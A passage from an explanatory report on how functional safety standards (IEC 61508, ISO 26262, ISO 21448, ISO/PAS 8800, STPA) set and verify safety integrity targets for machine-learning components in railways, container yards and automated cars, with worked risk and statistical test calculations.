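The sixth kind is assistance systems, which they thought would normally need no SIL "if a human can always override the system". This is plausible for a device that only gives warnings to an already attentive driver, because if it fails to warn, the driver is no worse off than without it.

The claim is weaker for devices that act. The person has to notice the fault, understand it and respond in time, and a vehicle at 25 mph travels about 11 metres for each second of delay. If the system brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, the driver may not be able to cancel the braking before the car behind hits them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats this kind of false alarm as hazardous behaviour in its own right. It gives an example of a typical safety requirement, which is that the system must avoid unnecessary braking above comfort level in a particular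 scenario.

Braband and Schäbe supplied some of the contrary evidence themselves in their 2022 article. They begin by observing that, outside test areas, a human must always be able to overrule an AI decision in cars and medicine. They then report that fatal car accidents happened anyway, because people did not use the AI as intended or because the safety driver, who was supposed to take over, was distracted. Later in the article, they repeat the rule about assistance systems unchanged.

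Even a successful override can do harm. ISO/IEC describes a driver who takes control from an automated system because he doesn't know there is black ice on the road and can't see why the system is driving so carefully.

It is better to treat the human as a measure with its own failure probability. Suppose that a remote operator watches the yard and can stop the vehicle, but misses one person in ten. The operator then provides a factor of 10 out of the required risk reduction of 500. The automatic stopping function must still provide the remaining factor of 50, which falls in SIL 1. As with the warning horn, the operator's factor of 10 no longer counts if the operator only looks up when the camera raises an alarm. Car engineers already make a similar judgement when they rate controllability for each hazardous event.

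The word "normally" allows for all this, and Braband and Schäbe insisted on a hazard and risk analysis in every case, even when it shows that no SIL is necessary. Their remark about assistance systems is best read as a guess about how such analyses tend to turn out, so a company could not cite it as a reason to skip one.

### Support from standards bodies and assessors

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 takes a similar position. Its stated purpose is to examine AI in safety functions "while maintaining existing risk reduction concepts". It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.

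ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives this view limited support, because it addresses only the second of the three steps for reducing risk under IEC 61508, guards and protective devices. It offers no method for AI in the first step, inherently safe design, or the third, information for users. A trained camera that stops the yard vehicle is therefore in scope. A learned program that redesigned the yard's routes so that people and vehicles never met would belong to the first step, and one that wrote safety instructions for new workers would belong to the third. A black-box analysis might handle both programs well, but an owner could not cite TR 5469 as authority for using it on them.

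The first part of the planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still meant to be used together with the applicable functional safety standards. The third part, which contains examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The clearest later statement by an assessor is in Röhrig's (2025) *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, TÜV Rheinland's final report on its part in safe.trAIn. After reviewing the standards, he concluded that the existing rules still apply unchanged to functions at the level of the whole train, even if some components use machine learning. The rules he meant are the European Union's common safety method for risk assessment, EN 50126, and EN 50129, which covers safety-related signalling electronics.

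Röhrig reached a quite different conclusion about software. EN 50716, the European railway software standard, marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer who uses them anyway must justify this for the particular application and show case by case that the chosen measures are effective enough for the SIL, because no ready-made package of measures exists. This conclusion separates setting the requirement from checking the component, as Braband and Schäbe had done five years earlier.

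Röhrig's agreement is not fully independent, because Schäbe works for the same testing company and Braband's employer, Siemens Mobility, was a partner in the project. The agreement also concerns which rules apply. A stronger test of the premises would be to give two teams of analysts the same train, tell only one team that it contains a neural network, and compare the hazards they find.

### A target and the evidence for meeting it

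If the premises hold, analysts can set a target for a learned component, but this does not show that any component reaches it. Braband and Schäbe stated explicitly in 2022 that once analysts have determined a SIL for a function that uses AI, someone must also demonstrate that the function achieves it. At that time, they knew of no complete published safety argument for an AI application. They still preferred to work with the standards already in force, and thought this might be quicker than demanding new ones.

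The railway evidence since then fits this division. Meller and colleagues report that their project did not aim for a full safety case, only to demonstrate how one could proceed. The safe.trAIn project described it as challenging to match an application's SIL requirements with machine learning metrics. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that railways do not currently use AI in situations such as an obstacle on the rails, where lives depend on a higher SIL. None of this counts against the black-box argument. If the yard's camera misses one person in 50 when the target is one in 500, the target is still correct and gives the owner a reason to reject the camera.

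The division is not strict, though. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* allows that developers may have to shift shares of the accepted risk between scenarios once they know how well the finished system performs. The early allocations are therefore provisional, as they already were for Fowler's pedestrian crossing.

### Is setting a target trivial?

The analysis can change what people build, or show that the learned component needs no safety target at all. It is therefore useful even if, as a critic could object, setting a target is easy and the whole difficulty lies in meeting it. The objection has some merit, since a demanding SIL protects nobody unless the system meets it.

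Suppose the yard's owner slows the vehicle so that only one collision in 1,000 is fatal, instead of one in ten. With the other figures unchanged, the risk without a stopping function falls to 0.00005 deaths a year. The required risk reduction factor is then only 5, which is below the range of SIL 1. The camera would no longer need a SIL to prevent deaths, though the owner would still have to consider injuries separately. This calculation does not require examining a neural network, and its result may spare the owner a safety case that nobody yet knows how to write.

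Under the automated driving framework, the required integrity has a similarly wide range, from QM (ordinary quality management is enough) to ASIL D. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the assessment can also set numerical requirements for the risk reduction measures.

Another measure can also take over the whole safety task. Braband and Schäbe saw this as one of two ways to avoid a full assessment of the AI, along with using it where there are no critical consequences. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes such a design from a study for the International Union of Railways, presented in July 2025. A learned model processes camera images and outputs a proposal, for example that the track is free. A separate controller then checks the proposal against rules about the path's geometry, the gauge, and the parallelism and curvature of the rails.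 Safety depends only on the controller, so nobody has to justify the model's inner workings.

CLEARSY supported the idea with a proof of concept that used U-Net, a type of neural network that labels the regions of an image. Geometric rules could clearly reject a "track" whose rails are too far apart, but it is less obvious how they would detect a person the model had missed between two correctly identified rails. Before relying on the controller alone for safety, the analysts would have to determine which hazardous errors its rules can catch, and the rest would still need other protection.

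## The view that the analysis must be widened for learned systems

The container-yard vehicle keeps to one lane and a train keeps to its track, so analysts can count from outside how often people get in the way. A self-driving car chooses its own lane, speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, and it usually relies on neural networks to detect what is on the road. Several groups of car engineers have concluded that their industry's standard hazard analysis does not fit such a vehicle. They still want a hazard analysis before design, but they want it to cover more kinds of behaviour and assume less about drivers and traffic.

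### How ISO 26262 analyses a car

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its name for the black-box phase is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) places the HARA in a concept phase where the software architecture and hardware platform do not yet matter.

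Engineers first define the item, which is a function of the whole vehicle. The item definition covers normal behaviour, limits, interfaces and surroundings. They then use brainstorming, quality records or field studies to list the ways the item could malfunction, and combine each malfunction with the operating situations in which it could matter. A dangerous combination is called a hazardous event. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that does not slow down properly, which leads to a hazardous event only when a pedestrian is nearby.

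The engineers give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the vehicle is in that situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently), and the German car industry association publishes tables of typical values. Controllability for an average trained driver in a fit state runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). If no rating is zero, the engineers add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the most demanding, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

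Suppose a car driving through a town fails to brake for a pedestrian. The pedestrian could die, so the severity is S3. Cars in towns are often near pedestrians, so the exposure is E4. If nobody in the car can brake and the pedestrian can't jump clear, the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives level D. If an attentive driver could easily brake in time, the engineers might choose C1 instead. The sum is then 8, which gives level B, although the failure, the speed and the pedestrian are the same.

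| Potentially fatal event (S3) | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

In the first row, even an easily controllable failure gets level B when the possible harm is fatal and the situation is common. This counts against Braband and Schäbe's guess that assistance systems normally need no SIL.

Finally, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall brake for a pedestrian in its path", for each hazardous event and attach the level to the goal. Every requirement later derived from the goal inherits that level. For hardware, the level limits random failures to 10 per billion hours at level D and 100 at levels B and C. For software, it determines how rigorous the development must be.

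*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 does not state the risk acceptance criteria behind its integrity levels or how much risk reduction each level requires. A HARA therefore leaves the tolerable risk implicit, as a risk graph does.

### Harm with nothing broken

ISO 26262, the car standard, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". IEC 61508 has no such condition. A system malfunctions when it departs from what its designers intended, so the ISO 26262 definition presupposes that the intended behaviour is safe.

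*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first "eyes-off" driving system, uses potholes to illustrate the gap. If the item definition does not require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so engineers will not derive a safety goal for it or build protection against it.

Conventional software can also cause harm while doing what its designers specified. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, describe an automatic emergency brake with a pedestrian in front of the car and a heavy truck behind it. Braking hard risks a collision with the truck, and braking gently risks killing the pedestrian. They saw no obvious way to specify a function that avoids both collisions.

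Learned perception adds a different difficulty, because engineers can reduce its errors but can't remove them all the way they can remove a bug. A car might be required to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre along the road. According to the BMW framework, no current perception system can do this every time, and intensive testing will always find cases where it fails. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve any error they identify, except random hardware failures, for which the standard allows a certain rate.

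### Controllability without a driver

The car industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, a human supervises the driving at all times. At level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over on request, and at the highest levels the car never relies on a driver.

With a driver present, engineers can handle failures the driver cannot control separately from those the driver can correct. The BMW framework gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel cannot control a sudden, extreme steering movement, so it needs level D protection. Engineers can provide this with a simple limit on the steering force, which involves no cameras or neural networks. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the remaining failures usually get a C1 rating and need only quality management. One such failure per 1,000 hours might be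 acceptable, and engineers can check that rate on the road.

Schildbach observed that controllability generally rises to C3 when there is no driver. Only the last column of the table above then applies, so the level for a potentially fatal event depends on exposure alone. The parts of the car that detect danger, which are often learned, have to meet the resulting high levels.

The rating still has some meaning, because ISO 26262 counts the reactions of passengers and people near the vehicle, such as a cyclist who can swerve. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) propose adding the automated system itself to the list of those who can control an event. But if analysts count the car's own emergency braking when they rate the danger, they include the protection too early, which is the mistake Fowler warned about.

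### Exposure as a driving decision

For an ordinary car, engineers can estimate exposure from statistics about how people drive, because a faulty brake does not change how often the driver passes a school. Warg and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle's exposure cannot be separated from its behaviour in this way, because its earlier decisions determine which situations it encounters later.

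They illustrate this with a braking fault. A car that can slow down by only 4 m/s² on dry asphalt is dangerous with a human at the wheel, because the driver expects stronger braking when pressing the pedal hard. An automated car that receives information about the fault can leave longer gaps and drive more slowly. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 35 km/h with the weakened brakes stops in about the same distance, 12 metres, as one travelling at 50 km/h with brakes twice as strong. If the designers have programmed the automated car to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will seldom need more than 4 m/s² anyway.

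An exposure rating for "needs to brake hard" would therefore depend on the design that the rating is supposed to guide. Warg and colleagues feared that this would lead to circular proofs. They also objected to using one fixed frequency for all conditions, because snow depends on the season and pedestrians run into the road more often on some streets than on others.

Putze and colleagues made the same point about routes. A car that mostly uses motorways will spend more time behind trucks, and so will a system that works only in traffic jams. They criticised an earlier study by de Gelder and others, which had measured exposure to scenarios while experienced human drivers followed a prescribed route, because an automated car may meet those scenarios more or less often than the drivers did.

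### ISO 21448 and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm from functional insufficiencies. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives examples of the two kinds of insufficiency. Engineers may specify the wrong behaviour, such as braking too gently in some scenario, or a component may perform too poorly, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. For the detector, this might be bad weather or an obstacle with an unusual appearance.

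Putze and colleagues worked through two versions of a case in which sheets of ice fall from the roof of a truck and no part of the car behind it has failed. In the first, the car's sensors can detect the load of the vehicle ahead only to a limited extent, so the car does not increase its distance. When the ice starts to fall, the car may be too close to avoid it. In the second, the designers have specified a poor evasive manoeuvre. The falling ice triggers it, and the car swerves towards a vehicle in the next lane or starts to skid.

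The standard separates effects from causes. Under Clause 6, engineers identify hazardous vehicle behaviour and its possible consequences, and under Clause 7 they look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind that behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the first step as working "without the regard for" causes. Engineers can still use HAZOP guide words in this step. For the function of stopping behind a stationary vehicle, the guide words produce the entries "no braking", "less braking than needed" and "more braking than needed".

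ISO 21448 has no ASILs. If severity or controllability is zero, the engineers document why. Otherwise they set an acceptance criterion for the risk, which may use GAMAB, ALARP or another principle. An example in the standard converts this criterion into a permitted rate of hazardous behaviour:

$$R=\frac{A}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}$$

Here $R$ is the permitted rate of the hazardous behaviour and $A$ is the acceptable rate of the harm. $p_1$ is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous scenario, $p_2$ that nobody avoids the accident, and $p_3$ that the accident is severe enough to cause the harm. Suppose society accepts one fatal collision in 100 million hours. If one failure to brake in ten occurs with a pedestrian ahead, nobody can avoid the resulting collision, and one such collision in ten is fatal, the car may fail to brake at most once in a million hours, a limit that railway engineers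 would call a tolerable hazard rate.

Putze and colleagues found several faults in the scheme. The formula covers only one path to an accident, but the ice can hit the car after either of two behaviours, so engineers have to add the risks of both. The example also treats the three probabilities as known from field data, although all of them can depend on the automated system. The standard gives no reason for leaving exposure out of its initial decision or for reducing the other two ratings to yes or no.

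The standard's definitions are also circular, because it says a hazard comes from hazardous behaviour but never defines hazardous behaviour. To fix this, Putze and colleagues proposed returning to the general definition of a hazard, which IEC 61508 also uses.

ISO 21448 nevertheless has some regulatory force. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in it, and a German regulation accepts compliance with it as evidence of a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

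Czarnecki and Kuwajima considered black-box analysis too coarse for learned perception, because a single wrong output is rarely dangerous. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten pictures a second moves 1.4 metres between pictures. It can make up for one missed detection by braking slightly harder, but after twenty in a row it has lost 28 metres of braking distance. They therefore describe hazardous behaviour by its size and duration, which can still be measured from outside the car.

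### A budget for each kind of accident

Warg and colleagues proposed replacing the HARA of ISO 26262 with a Quantitative Risk Norm. They had a practical interest in the problem, since several of them worked for companies developing automated driving. Their method starts from what happens to people and does not list malfunctions or traffic situations.

The norm divides consequences into classes, for example light, moderate and fatal injuries, and sets a maximum frequency for each. It can also include classes for frightening or annoying events, such as passing very close to a pedestrian at speed. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types by who is involved and how fast they collide. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, and the totals must stay within the norm:

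$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_{\nu_j,I_k}<f^{(\text{acceptable})}_{\nu_j}\quad\text{for every class }\nu_j$$

The term $f_{\nu_j,I_k}$ is the frequency with which incident type $I_k$ produces consequences in class $\nu_j$. In one of the paper's invented examples, 70 per cent of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30 per cent cause moderate ones. If the car is allowed one such collision per 100,000 hours, this type uses up seven light and three moderate injuries per million hours. The safety goal is to keep collisions of this type below that limit.

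This deals with all three objections. A collision counts against the limit whether it came from a broken wire, a programming error or a detector that missed someone, so the analysts need no separate category for malfunctions. They do not have to rate exposure or controllability either. The designers may meet the limit with any mixture of careful driving and quick reactions.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a norm can constrain driving. It allows one collision with a pedestrian at 20 to 30 km/h in 10 million hours, and assumes that a car meets a pedestrian in the road once in 100 hours on an urban road at 30 km/h and once in a million hours on a highway at 50 km/h. Dividing each of these times by 10 million hours gives the permitted probability of such a collision per encounter, one in 100,000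 on the urban road and one in ten on the highway. The paper also describes a related method in which engineers simulate how well the car avoids pedestrians from each starting speed. If the result falls short of the norm, the car may not drive that fast on that road. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues) goes further and has the car assess the norm while driving.

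Warg and colleagues also claimed that the norm lets engineers guarantee a complete set of safety goals, because they can define the incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one. This guarantee covers only outcomes. "Collision with a pedestrian" includes a child behind a parked van even if nobody has thought of the van, but it doesn't help engineers identify parked vans as a danger. They must look for such scenarios in the design phase instead, where the same people may overlook the same things. Incidents that the car causes between other road users, without being hit itself, are also harder to classify.

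A budget raises an ethical question that an ASIL hides. Designers might find it harder to avoid children than adults and assign most of the permitted deaths to collisions with children. The total could still meet the norm, but Warg and colleagues did not think anyone would accept this. They acknowledged that explicit limits on how many people a car may kill or injure would be controversial, but argued that existing standards already set such limits implicitly.

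### Listing behaviours and not causes

In the BMW framework's first analysis, engineers pair each traffic scenario with an undesired behaviour of the vehicle, such as false braking. They do not consider causes at this stage, since a level 3 system could brake falsely because of a software fault, a flipped bit in the hardware or a neural network's classification error.

They also include only the features of a scenario that affect the consequences. Rain makes a late braking reaction more likely, but the framework leaves it out of the first analysis because rain does not change what happens afterwards. This keeps the list of scenarios manageable, but the distinction is not always clear. Rain also makes the road slippery, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima class road friction among the conditions that affect whether bad behaviour leads to harm.

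For short-lived scenarios, the engineers multiply the rate of the scenario by the probabilities of the behaviour, a collision and an injury. In one example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead in a motorway traffic jam, at an estimated rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the car never reacts, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the risk is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is 0.4 per cent of the rate of severe and fatal injuries assumed for human drivers, so the engineers accept the risk and set no requirement.

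The example of a vehicle blocking part of the lane assumes one such encounter in 50 hours, a certain collision if the car does not react, and a death in one collision in ten. With a budget of one death in a billion hours, the car may fail to react in only one encounter in two million. Compliance with ISO 26262 also requires an ASIL, and the ratings S3, E2 and C3 give ASIL B, the second lowest. Yet the permitted failure rate is 10⁻⁸ hazardous failures per hour, which is at the strict end of SIL 3 in IEC 61508. The figures are only illustrative, but a manufacturer who looked only at the ASIL could easily underestimate what the car has to achieve.

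The engineers may also change the product. Under the framework, they should leave out an automatic lane change if making it safe would require an unrealistically low failure rate.

### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not any part has failed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For a self-driving car, the diagram could include the driving computer, the brakes, a remote operator and the company that approves software updates.

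Next, the analysts look for ways each command could be unsafe. For the command to brake, they might write the following.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not brake for a pedestrian in the lane |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It brakes hard on an empty road with a truck close behind |
| Given at the wrong time | It starts braking too late to stop |
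| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in front |

Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe command. The computer might register the lane as empty because a detector missed the pedestrian or a correct message arrived late. A remote operator might tell a stopped car to drive on without being able to see who is in front of it. The same questions apply to people, programs and neural networks, so a learned component needs no special category.

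The first entries in the table closely resemble a HAZOP or a functional hazard assessment. The main gain comes from the diagram, which includes operators and organisations that an analysis of the car alone would leave out. But the analysts need to know which controllers exist and what information each one receives, and this may still be undecided early in a project.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds below the vehicle

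ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), places hazard and risk analysis "beyond the scope of this document". That work is left to vehicle-level engineering under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards such as ISO TS 5083 for automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 applies once a safety requirement has been assigned to an AI system, either because the AI performs the function or because it acts as a safety mechanism for another part.

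Below that point, ISO adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems and a method for deriving requirements on the AI from the vehicle's requirements. It also covers the life cycle of data sets, testing, safety arguments, retraining and monitoring in service. Annexes contain a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning and a worked STPA example. The scope is wider than that of ISO 21448 in one respect, since it includes an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance but does not need to interpret the surrounding traffic.

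This division of labour resembles Braband and Schäbe's. Vehicle engineers set the requirement, and AI specialists work out what it means for their component. According to the BMW framework, guidance on the first step is lacking for level 3 cars, because ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not adequately explain how to do so. The framework also states that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its recommended implementation methods with the integrity level, so they are the same for a level A network and a level D network.

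### Do the repairs stay outside the box?

Those who hold that the analysis applies unchanged can reply that the repairs describe what the vehicle does and what happens to people, and that analysts can use them without inspecting a neural network. On this view, the repairs correct the list of deviations that analysts consider and leave the principle of black-box analysis intact.

The reply succeeds against the objection about malfunctions. ISO 26262 considers only hazards caused by malfunctions, but a strict black-box analysis has no reason to restrict hazards by their cause. Removing the restriction, as Putze and colleagues proposed, would make the car standard more of a black-box method. According to the BMW framework, engineers outside the car industry already treat the definition of a safe function, and the limits of its sensors, as part of functional safety. Fowler gives an example without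 AI, a pedestrian crossing whose lights allow too little time to cross.

It also succeeds against the objection about controllability. Whether a person can step in depends on the people around the controller, and engineers can record that nobody can. The rating scale is less useful in that case, but the same would be true for a driverless car with entirely hand-written software.

The reply is weaker on exposure. The yard's analysts could observe the entry rate, but for a self-driving car the corresponding figure depends on the design. Under Krook and colleagues' assumptions, the permitted collision probability differs by a factor of 10,000 between the urban road and the highway, so analysts cannot set a single target for the braking function without knowing where and how the car will drive. They can still limit collisions per hour for the whole car, but this limit is little more than a statement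 of what society will tolerate, and it gives little guidance to an engineer building a pedestrian detector.

A defender of black-box analysis could correctly answer that a driving policy is visible from outside, since it consists of speeds, gaps and routes. Analysts could include an assumed policy in the item definition, but they would have to repeat the analysis whenever the designers changed the policy or training produced a car that drove differently from the assumption. STPA requires a similar concession, because its control diagram shows some of the system's interior, though not the weights of any network.

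Braband and Schäbe's principle is therefore better supported than their claim that analysts can use existing methods unchanged. An engineer who applied the ISO 26262 HARA as written to a self-driving car could miss the pothole and would have to guess the exposure. Most of these problems have little to do with learning, since a hand-written program with the same freedom to choose its speed and route would cause them too. Similarly, according to the BMW framework, its statistical methods are largely applicable whatever the technology, with extra care for problems such as over-fitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

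## The view that the target can be set but not shown to be met

The yard calculation and the car engineers' accident budgets both give a number for how often a function may fail. ISO/IEC holds that the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. Many sceptics agree, but they doubt that anyone can show that a learned component reaches that level.

Braband and Schäbe are confident in the hazard analysis but share some of this doubt. They found that assessing even a very simple learned model requires complicated mathematics.

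### The "not recommended" entry in IEC 61508

Table A.2 of Part 3 grades techniques for designing software architecture. Its 2010 entry for "artificial intelligence / fault correction" marks the technique as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. As in the railway software standard, developers may still use a technique with this grade, but they have to justify it.

The entry is narrower than its title suggests. According to Part 7 of the standard, AI may forecast faults by calculating trends, correct faults, and support maintenance and supervision, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. A rule-based program for supervising and maintaining a control system is quite different from a network trained on pictures of people. The next entry, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grade, which supports Braband and Schäbe's reading that the table does not cover a trained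 person detector.

*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader reading of the entry, under which the standard discourages AI even for diagnostics.

Braband and Schäbe's reading fits the text better, but it does not help a developer much. If the entry does not cover a trained detector, the developer still has to satisfy the other tables, which the committee wrote for human-written programs. ISO/IEC went through each of these tables and found that many techniques carry over, such as error-detecting codes and modular design. Others apply only to part of the system. Engineers can follow coding standards for the C++ libraries that run a network, but applying them to the trained model itself is very difficult. Formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

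In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot deal with software whose internal structure people cannot analyse. He largely exempts older AI programs built from explicit logical rules, because engineers can check most of them by standard methods. The IET, a British engineering institution, describes the same gap in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) and expects developers to close it with alternative safety arguments. It notes that British practice allows an argument from first principles where no recognised standard fits, and recommends caution where the consequences could be severe.

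The third edition will probably change the formal position. ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that the entry on AI was under review. The enquiry on the draft of the new Part 3, IEC (2025), ended in May 2025, and IEC says voting on the new Part 2 will close on 13 November 2026. According to *desirable properties of software*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the new edition grades techniques by systematic capability instead of by SIL. Systematic capability expresses how well a development process guards against systematic failures. It is only one aspect of meeting a SIL, and the numerical failure target is another.

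A revised table could therefore remove the words "not recommended" without giving developers any new evidence about failure rates. The new edition's scope clause also does not cover class III technology. CENELEC's railway committee has more modest plans, intending only to clarify that the corresponding table in its software standard is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions, and to give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

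### No prior specification and no separate tests

ISO/IEC gives several reasons why learned components are hard to verify. The most basic is that nobody writes a full specification beforehand. For the yard's light curtain, the supplier might specify that the vehicle must start braking within a fifth of a second after something interrupts any beam. A tester can interrupt each beam and time the response. For the camera, the choice of training pictures and error measure largely replaces such a specification. If six of the pictures show a worker carrying a ladder, the developers have in effect required the network to recognise people with ladders, but nobody can identify the weights that meet this requirement.

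ISO/IEC gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians on the road. It is unclear how engineers would define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. But ISO/IEC also mentions existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which define detection by a certain number of pixels or measurement samples and a tolerance. Engineers can trace such a definition into the software, whatever technology they use. The lack of a specification is therefore a bigger problem when the task depends on recognising what something is than when size and position are enough.

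Engineers also cannot test each protective measure in a neural network separately. In conventional software, they usually design the measures not to interfere with each other. Suppose the yard's camera misses people who crouch and people in dark rain jackets. In a detector written by hand, programmers could add a rule for each case and test each separately. With a neural network, developers add pictures of both and retrain, which can change every weight. They can't isolate the effect of the crouching pictures, and the jacket pictures may make the network worse at recognising someone it used to detect, so they have to repeat all the tests after every such addition.

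Tests based on program structure also lose much of their value. In ordinary software, the branches roughly match the cases in the problem, so a tester who exercises every branch has covered many of the cases. A typical image network does much the same arithmetic for every picture, so a tester who runs each calculation once learns almost nothing about which people the network will fail to detect.

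The camera may still be safe. Engineers can normally justify a limited number of tests by understanding how the program handles the inputs between those tested. Without that understanding, they have to rely much more on the number of tests and on how well the tests represent the yard.

### How many failure-free trials the target needs

Suppose the yard's owner ignores the inside of the camera and stages entries into the lane. If the camera misses each person with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, it completes $n$ trials without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The permitted probability of failure on demand was 0.002. For 95 per cent confidence, a camera exactly at this limit must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

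$$(1-0.002)^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.998}\approx 1{,}497$$

The owner therefore needs about 1,500 entries without a miss. Real entries happen once every two years, so waiting for them would take 3,000 years. If staff stage an entry every five minutes, the trials take 125 hours. This is feasible, which counts against the claim that nobody can ever test a learned component against a SIL.

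The same calculation gives the following minimum evidence for the upper limit of each SIL.

| SIL | Highest probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

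Braband and Schäbe's 2020 paper gives 3 million hours for SIL 1, but this figure would be correct for SIL 2. The SIL 1 upper limit of 0.00001 failures per hour implies only 300,000 hours. The paper's figure of 300 million hours for SIL 4 follows from that level's upper limit. The correction makes service evidence more realistic for SIL 1, since a thousand units running continuously would accumulate 300,000 hours in less than two weeks. The same fleet would need 34 years to reach the SIL 4 figure.

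A camera that meets the target may still fail the test. If its true probability of failure is 0.001, half the permitted value, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 1,497 trials without a miss. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it must miss no more than about one person in 14,000. The owner could decide in advance on a longer test that allows one miss, but this would take about 2,370 trials.

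Making the trials representative is harder than running the required number of them. Suppose the camera misses everyone who wears a dark rain jacket at dusk, and that one real entry in 200 happens under these conditions. The camera's probability of failure is then at least 0.005, two and a half times the limit. It could still pass without a miss if staff stage all 1,500 entries in daylight. If the trial conditions are instead drawn at random from those of real entries, the chance that no trial includes a dark rain jacket at dusk is only about one in 1,800.

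ISO/IEC accepts statistical evaluation only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in service. For rare events with serious consequences, it suggests adding more examples to the input data in proportion to the risk. Braband and Schäbe similarly require all copies of a trained system to operate in similar environments, and mention limiting where the system may be used as a possible safeguard. Ladkin considered statistical methods usable in theory but called them controversial for safety-related software. At the yard, the 1,500 trials are convincing only if the owner knows when and how people enter the lane, and the earlier estimate rested on a single recorded entry. Railway engineers face the same difficulty when they test obstacle detectors.

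### A classifier with a failure budget

An assessor who can calculate how a model will fail does not have to rely on trials alone. Braband and Schäbe demonstrated this with their classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured quantity. It labels an object "left" if the measurement is at or below a threshold $z$. Suppose it is dangerous to label a "left" object "right". If "left" measurements follow a bell curve with mean $m_L$ and spread (standard deviation) $\sigma_L$, the probability of this error is

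$$\alpha=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-m_L}{\sigma_L}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe gave half of this allowance to the hardware and the other half, 0.05, to the learned classifier. They divided the classifier's share as

$$0.05=\alpha+2\gamma,\qquad \alpha=0.025,\quad \gamma=0.0125$$

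The term $2\gamma$ covers the possibility that the engineers have misjudged the mean or the spread, since they estimate both from a sample. Each has a confidence bound that is wrong with probability $\gamma$.

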